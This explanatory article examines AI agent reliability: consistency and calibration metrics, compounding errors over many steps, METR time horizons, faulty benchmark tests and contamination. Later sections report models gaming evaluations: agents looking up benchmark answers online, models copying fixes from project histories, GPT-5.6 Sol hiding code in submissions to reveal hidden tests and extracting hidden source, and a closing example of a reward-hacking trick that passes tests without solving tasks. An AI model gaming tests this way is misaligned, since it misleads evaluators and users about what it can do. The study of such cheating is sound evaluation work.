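Averaged over tasks, outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the prediction variance. System A, which always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, therefore scores 1, while System B, which gets each question right 80% of the time, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails every task on every attempt also scores 1. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

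An earlier preprint had a mistake in this calculation, which the version published at the ICML conference corrects. The old formula gave a task zero unless all five attempts had the same result, so a task with four successes scored the same as one with three. The corrected formula gives the first task 0.36 and the second 0.04.

With only five attempts, the new formula tends to make agents look slightly more consistent than they are, because a small sample understates the variance. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with a true success rate of 0.8 scores 0.49 instead of 0.36. According to Princeton, the metric is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate how the agent would behave over many more.

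The most accurate agent completes 80.0% of tasks. Its outcome consistency of 0.85 implies a prediction variance of about 0.04. The total variance at this accuracy is 0.16, so about a quarter of it comes from differences between runs and the rest from differences between tasks. This agent is much closer to System A than to System B. Running at temperature zero probably contributes to its consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that the same agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that developers often need for the best accuracy.

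Agents repeated the types of action more consistently than their order, so two runs may use the same tools in a different sequence. This makes the agents harder to audit. Resource use also varied, and the scores correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

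### Which parts improved

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Reliability improves less than accuracy, but the two scales make the difference look larger than it is. The least accurate agent already has a reliability of 0.69, against 0.85 for the most accurate one, so there is little room for a large gain. A fairer comparison is the distance to a perfect score, which falls between these two agents by about half for reliability (from 0.31 to 0.15) and by about three quarters for accuracy (from 83.3 to 20 points).

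Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse. Rising accuracy alone can improve calibration without improving discrimination. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so it becomes better calibrated as it becomes more accurate, but its confidence still doesn't help anyone find its mistakes.

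The most accurate agent has an accuracy of 80.0% and a calibration of 0.80, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than chance. Another agent is less accurate, at 74.6%, but has a calibration of 0.93 and the best discrimination of all 15 agents, at 0.75.

Paraphrasing requests reduced the agents' accuracy more than tool faults did, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for tool faults, but only two did for paraphrases. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 for paraphrases. At that score, an accuracy of 75% would fall to 63% when users word the same requests differently. One possible reason for the difference is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while nothing alerts the agent when it misreads an instruction.

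The paraphrase score may understate the problem because it compares two averages. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 80 with the paraphrases, but only 60 tasks are in both groups, it gets a perfect score of 1 even though the wording decided the result of 40 tasks.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy ensures reliability only when it is perfect. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests. Agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ in reliability as much as Systems A and B do.

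The formula for outcome consistency shows that each side is partly right. An agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy therefore raises the minimum consistency, but an agent with 80% accuracy can still score anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

The dashboard also partly supports the objection. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, so the overall score adds little to a ranking by accuracy. Accuracy correlates less with the individual metrics, at about 0.5 for discrimination, 0.4 for outcome consistency and 0.1 for paraphrase robustness. Fifteen agents are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the individual metrics clearly contain information that accuracy lacks, and averaging them into an overall score hides most of it.

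*Humanity's First Exam* tests the same objection at much higher accuracy. The best models scored 97% but still failed about one family in seven. That is a large problem for an unattended system that needs all 16 answers in a family to be right, though a small one if a person reads each answer.

### Combining unlike measures into one score

The overall score follows accuracy so closely mainly because of predictability, which Rabanser and colleagues represent by the Brier metric alone. Predictability varies far more between agents than consistency or robustness does. It accounts for more than three quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest overall scores. The Brier metric also equals accuracy for an agent that always reports complete confidence.

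If the ranking used discrimination instead of the Brier metric, the most accurate agent would fall from third place to joint eighth, level with an agent that completes only 27.6% of tasks. Either choice is defensible, since the Brier metric measures calibration as well as discrimination, but discrimination matters more to someone who wants to know which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics and weights are partly subjective. They also address the objection that more consistency isn't always better, since a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time would be useless. They answer that users can reweight the categories or leave some out. That is reasonable, but it's also a reason to publish the separate scores and give little weight to the total.

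They leave safety out of the total because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score can also hide them. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. Recent models broke the rules less often, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. A customer-service company would learn more from the number of serious violations than from a score of 0.99.

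The reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. Because programmers can review code before running it, they use coding assistants that often fail. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful there, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable without supervision if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

### Symptoms and their causes

A low score on one of these metrics is a symptom that can have several causes. If an agent does worse with paraphrased instructions, its training may have covered too few ways of making a request, or the scaffold may handle some wordings badly. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of the request when it wrote the paraphrase, in which case the test is at fault.

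Consistent results can also come from the software or the benchmark rather than the model. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because a software import was missing. Such failures recur on every run, so they look like a lack of ability. The team also found that some agents looked up the answers on websites hosting the benchmark. An agent that does this reliably looks both accurate and consistent. The team says the final version closes these loopholes, but each benchmark still had only one scaffold, so the study can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

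Finding the source of the visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* would take a further experiment. If a model miscounts the mugs that aren't steaming, a researcher could replace the picture with a written list of which mugs are steaming. If the model then answered correctly, the fault would lie in how it reads the picture. The researcher could then test whether a higher image resolution removes the error, which would point to inference, or whether only further training does.

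## How errors build up over many steps

An agent can fail a long task even if every step is easy. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. With 99% accuracy per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

Repairing mistakes makes a large difference. If the agent catches and fixes 90% of them, only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake behind, and the agent finishes the same task about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

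The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued from the formula without repair in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token after another. LeCun's argument assumes that accuracy per step is constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects itself. The calculation with repair is optimistic because it assumes that the agent notices a mistake before later steps depend on it and that repairs cause no new mistakes. An agent will probably notice that a program has crashed, but little would prompt it to recheck a wrong date that it has treated as correct.

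Even without repair, the formula sets no fixed limit on the length of a task, because p can improve. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 80% probability | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
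| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to its score on a single-step test, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short-task benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or slips while carrying out a good plan, and they wanted to measure only the slips. They therefore gave each model the knowledge it needed, in a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. They also supplied the plan by giving the model one word to look up in each turn. The model looked up the word's number and added it to a running total.

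The team tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no additional knowledge.

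The team also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could have fallen because the text had become longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they added errors, although the number of turns stayed the same. They call this further drop self-conditioning.

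A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Even Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, made more mistakes at turn 100 after a faulty history, although they were almost perfect after a correct one.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why so few runs were free of mistakes. It matters when an agent could still recover, because an agent that has missed one mistake becomes more likely to make others. The calculation with a constant 90% repair rate may therefore be too optimistic.

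Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not solve the problem. But deletion can remove information that an agent needs, as happened in Claude Code in March 2026.

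In another experiment, the team measured how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six words. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If mistakes were independent and GPT-5 never corrected any, its result would correspond to one mistake in about 9,750 steps. It may have made mistakes more often and corrected them while reasoning.

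These models are from 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. Real tasks also have many possible actions and often several valid plans. Sinha and colleagues consider good performance on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They do report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

### A half-life for AI agents

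Most real tasks have no obvious number of steps, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long a human expert takes to do them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

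Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. His rationale is that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt, so this is the p^n argument with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines like radioactive decay. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h,

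success = 2^(−t/h).

Success is 80% when t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's description implies one of only a little over one hour.

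Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change:

success = exp(−(λt)^κ).

The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This convinced Ord that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. If κ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which is 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to 27 minutes, but Ord was still puzzled that a model with such a large gap had a κ similar to that of other agents.

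Hamilton suggests that agents overcome problems as they work and that humans are better at this. But METR compared success on short tasks with success on long ones, rather than tracking an agent minute by minute, and Hamilton himself warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

### Differences between tasks

Differences between tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate never changes during a task. Overall, it succeeds on 50% of tasks that are about three hours long and 80% of tasks that are about 40 minutes long. From the three-hour figure, Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while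 the easy tasks keep the success rate up at long lengths.

METR's tasks do differ in how likely a model is to complete them, even when they take people similar amounts of time. GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, is about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

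*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as a task 4.7 times longer. The 80% horizon therefore depends on whether the task is of average difficulty or picked at random. For a model that a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, the reanalysis put the horizon at about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random one. METR's own newer figure was 42 minutes.

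The 110-minute estimate is close to the 93 minutes that a constant failure rate predicts, so differences between tasks may account for much of the gap. But the 80% horizon also depends strongly on the statistical model, with estimates ranging from 5 to 110 minutes.

### The effect of the fitted curve

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It assumes that success follows a logistic curve,

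success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is then h/4^(1/β). Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the fit has to accommodate these failures by making the whole curve flatter. This lowers the 80% horizon and often raises the 50% horizon.

As a test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 2.9 hours. Failures on short tasks therefore account for a large part of the gap between this model's measured 80% horizon and the one a constant failure rate would imply.

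Errors in the human completion times probably also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for these errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR considers both figures very uncertain.

The unusually large gap for Opus 4.5 may also be partly noise. METR found that curves with the same β for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than curves with a separate β for each model. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. The original suite also had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six samples between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

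Newer models don't provide a clearer test, because they solve many of the longest tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduces the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

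The results are hard to reconcile with one constant failure rate for all tasks, but they don't show whether the rate changes during a task. This uncertainty matters most to people who need very reliable agents. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although both fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

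METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria. Mistakes may go unnoticed for longer in ordinary work, where feedback is often slower and less clear. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results predict. This is consistent with mistakes being corrected less often in ordinary work, but real tasks differ from METR's in many other ways.

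### Errors that pass between modules

Engineers can use self-driving cars to study how errors spread between separate components. Cameras and laser scanners collect data, detection modules find vehicles and pedestrians in it, and a localisation module works out where they are. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error primary if a module causes it by itself, and propagated if a faulty input from the previous stage triggers it. A log records when each module failed, but not whether the error was primary or propagated.

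Their method infers this from timing. Let μ be the rate of primary errors in a module, and let tⱼ be the times of earlier errors in a module of the previous stage. In the version they use for their numerical test, the error rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σⱼ αβ e^(−β(t − tⱼ)).

Each upstream error triggers α further errors on average, and β determines how quickly its influence fades. If several modules feed into this one, each adds its own sum to λ(t). An error at time t is primary with probability μ/λ(t). The algorithm starts with guesses for μ, α and β, computes this probability for every error, uses the probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. To save time, Pan and colleagues divide the record into windows and ignore propagation from one window to the next.

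The method was tested on simulated records with known values. Two upstream modules each produced 0.2 errors per unit of time, and some of these errors triggered others in a third module. The table gives average estimates from 100 records, each 5,000 time units long. The last row follows from the other values.

| | True value | Without windows | 100 windows | 500 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.494 | 0.533 |
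| α for the two upstream modules | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.295, 0.294 | 0.281, 0.282 | 0.251, 0.250 |
| β for the two upstream modules | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.287, 0.289 | 0.290, 0.291 | 0.261, 0.262 |
| Propagated share of errors | 19% | 20% | 19% | 16% |

The averages are accurate unless the windows are too short, in which case the method counts some propagated errors as primary ones. Estimates from single records vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05 for α, even though each record contains roughly 3,100 errors in the third module.

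The method can estimate what share of errors is propagated without being able to tell which ones they are, because individual errors are much harder to classify. For example, if an error occurs two time units after the only recent upstream error, the probability that it is propagated is only 9%, even with the true values.

The simulated records came from the same formula that the method assumes, so this test can't show whether the formula describes real cars. For a more realistic test, Pan and colleagues used a driving simulator and injected detection errors at rates typical of snow, rain and fog. They fitted the model to 180 seconds of driving and predicted the number of localisation errors in the next 20 seconds. The predictions were much better than those of models that leave out propagation when the bad weather came and went, but there was little difference when the weather stayed the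 same.

The model could predict the number of errors accurately and still attribute them to the wrong causes. In a real car, fog could disturb several modules at once. Because the model assumes a constant rate of primary errors, it could count these simultaneous failures as propagated errors. Pan and colleagues say they still need to validate the method on real driving data.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

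A grader can mark a step wrong because of a mistake the model made at an earlier step. Suppose a model keeping a running total makes a mistake at turn 12 of 100 and adds every other number correctly. A grader who compares each total with the correct one marks 89 turns wrong, while a grader who checks each addition marks only one. A grader who sees only the final total can tell that it is wrong, but not which turn caused the error.

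Checking each addition works because every turn has one right answer, given the previous total. An agent's work is often harder to check step by step. Suppose a refund agent misreads the purchase date at step 3, applies the refund policy correctly to that date at step 9, and pays out the wrong amount at step 20. The harmful action at step 20 results from the mistake at step 3.

Final accuracy doesn't show whether an agent has one bad step or many slightly unreliable ones. For example, two agents might each complete half of their 20-step tasks, one because it fails at step 3 half the time and never anywhere else, and the other because it has a 3.4% chance of failing at every step. Making step 3 perfect would raise the first agent's success rate to 100% but the second's only to about 52%.

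A developer can find where a run went wrong by saving the agent's state after every step and restarting from each state many times. If 80% of restarts succeed from just before step 3 but only 10% succeed from just after it, that step reduced the chance of success by 70 percentage points. The changes at each step add up to the total loss, like the terms in Bottou and Bousquet's division. This takes many runs, and it only works if the developer can also restore everything the agent acted on, such as files and customer records.

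The 70-point loss shows where the mistake happened, but not whether the model or the scaffold caused it. The loss also depends on the steps that follow. If the agent checked the date again before paying, the same misreading at step 3 might reduce the score by only a few points.

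## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Restarting an agent from saved states can locate its mistake only if the final grades are right. Most programming benchmarks use automatic tests to grade programs, and these tests can fail a program that works or pass one that doesn't. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI audited benchmarks they had built or recommended and found faults in a large share of the tasks.

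### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original request and the code from before the fix. Its solution has to pass two sets of hidden tests, one that the old code failed and one that checks that the rest of the program still works. Many of the original problems had faulty tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified.

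The best score on them later rose by only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in February that looked for the reason. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems, or 82, had serious faults:

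- In 49 problems, the tests required details that the description doesn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the original fix repaired three and the tests check all of them.
- The other seven had various faults.

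The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit 138 problems that models often failed. Tests that reject working programs cause such failures, so faulty problems were much more likely to be audited. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. In particular, the audit would have missed most tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

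If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires or reproduce it from training data.

### How grading errors change a score

Let a be a system's true accuracy, m the share of its right answers that the grader marks wrong, and w the share of its wrong answers that the grader marks right. Then

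measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)w.

The recorded failures consist of a · m right answers and (1 − a)(1 − w) wrong ones. The table uses m = 0.05 and w = 0.02.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of recorded failures that are the test's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The same test is therefore adequate for a mediocre system and nearly useless for a very good one. A developer studying the 99% accurate system's failures would spend most of the time on right answers that the test had marked wrong.

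Writing x for the measured accuracy and solving for a gives

a = (x − w)/(1 − m − w).

This correction is unreliable for very accurate systems, because a small error in m changes the result too much. At a measured accuracy of 94.07% and with w = 0.02, the formula gives a true accuracy of 99% if m is 0.05 and 97.9% if m is 0.04, so the estimated error rate rises from 1% to 2.1%. If m is 0.06, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of slightly more than 100%. The correction also becomes unreliable as m + w approaches 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

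One system's m and w may also not hold for another. A model that happens to choose the function names the tests expect has a lower m than an equally good model that doesn't. If two models have the same m and w, and m + w is below 1, grading errors shrink the gap between their scores but can't reverse their order.

The share of faulty problems can't stand in for m either, because a faulty test may still accept some right answers. It is safer to regrade random samples of both the recorded passes and the failures by hand. Suppose the measured accuracy is 80%, and regrading shows that 95% of the passes and 30% of the failures were right answers. The true accuracy is then about 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82%. The two kinds of grading error nearly cancel, even though almost a third of the recorded failures were right answers.

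### Faulty tasks in other benchmarks

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

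Some of these faults make scores too high. An incomplete solution can pass a test that checks too little. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named them in 4.1%.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Neither its score nor the share of sound tasks is therefore a good estimate of its ability.

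FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had a much higher error rate than its makers expected. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revision released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, so outsiders had little chance to find these errors.

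| Benchmark | How the auditors chose tasks | Tasks found faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | review of the whole set | 147 | 42% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | review of the whole set | 24 | 48% |

SWE-bench Verified has the highest headline figure, 59.4%, but the lowest confirmed share of faulty tasks. The shares aren't strictly comparable because each group of auditors defined a serious fault differently.

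The revision of FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their ranking similar, according to an Epoch AI newsletter summarised in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on the consultancy blog Digital Applied. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5's score on the new version as about 75%.

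The faulty problems can explain much of this increase. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, 19 needed correction or removal. A model that solves 72.5% of the sound problems and fails every faulty one would score 0.725 × 31/50, or 45%, on the old version. The remaining 10 points, or about five problems, could be due to chance or a difference in how the testers ran the model.

How much work it takes to repair a test depends on where the fault lies. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. In one case, the grading program was at fault, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. In the other, the problem was misstated, so models had to answer it again, and Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. It also found a misstated public problem, which several models had answered correctly as written.

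Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in the airline tasks of τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues compared their agents' results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. All agents were clearly more accurate on the sound tasks, and calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability. If an agent reports 90% confidence and solves 90% of its tasks, but the answer key rejects a fifth of its correct solutions, its recorded accuracy is 72% and it looks overconfident by 18 percentage points.

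Consistency did not reliably improve on the sound tasks, probably because a wrong key usually rejects the same solution every time. The team left out the 24 faulty tasks instead of correcting their keys, so if those tasks were also harder, some of the gain in accuracy came from removing hard tasks.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with at least 6% wrong in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Label errors at this rate mattered less when even the best systems had much higher error rates.

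### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its problems or solutions were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve a share a of new problems and has also memorised the solutions to a random share c of the test. If it always passes the memorised ones, its score is

a + c(1 − a).

With a = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the model scores 68% but solves only 60% of the new problems that users bring. The leak is in the training data, but it causes an evaluation error by the definitions used here, because the answers on the test are correct and only the estimate of the model's ability is wrong.

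SWE-bench problems easily leak into training data because the code, the discussions and the fixes are all public. OpenAI first noticed the leak in its own model GPT-5.2. A hidden test required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, a judge model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, when given little more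 than the problem's ID.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also says models do better on problems they have seen, but its article gives no estimate of how many points this adds to a score. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning didn't necessarily use it during the test, and a model can also benefit from having read a solution that it can no longer recite.

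Contamination makes faulty tests more misleading. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the test, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix may fail it. Removing the faulty tests would reduce the first model's advantage but not eliminate it, because the memorised fix also passes a sound test. The best remedy is to compare scores on old problems with scores on equally difficult ones written after the model's training. However, equal difficulty is hard to establish, and once the new problems are published, later models may train on them.

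A model can also find a solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Like memorisation, this inflates scores, but testers can prevent it by deleting the records.

### How to count cheating

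Even with correct answers and sound tests, a score depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It considers a model to be cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

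| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

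Different rules for counting cheating can produce very different scores. Suppose a model cheats on five of ten long tasks, solves three of the others and fails two. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester leaves out the tasks where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure is right for a customer who wants working software, since a stolen answer is no use to them. But it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, so the result is too high if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. For Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

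Counting cheating as success is useful only for measuring how well a model can get a passing grade by any means. Any cheating that METR missed has the same effect as this rule, since the test marks a wrong answer right. METR also thinks that the scaffold's instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have given a different time horizon even under the standard rule.

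### Faulty graders as training rewards

When a developer uses faulty grades as training rewards, even a rare grading error can have a large effect on the model.

Suppose a model honestly tries to solve a programming task 98% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts. In the other 2%, it uses a trick that always passes the tests without solving the task. Assume each round of training multiplies each strategy's probability by its pass rate, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 100%.

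| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Recorded pass rate | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 51% | 49% |
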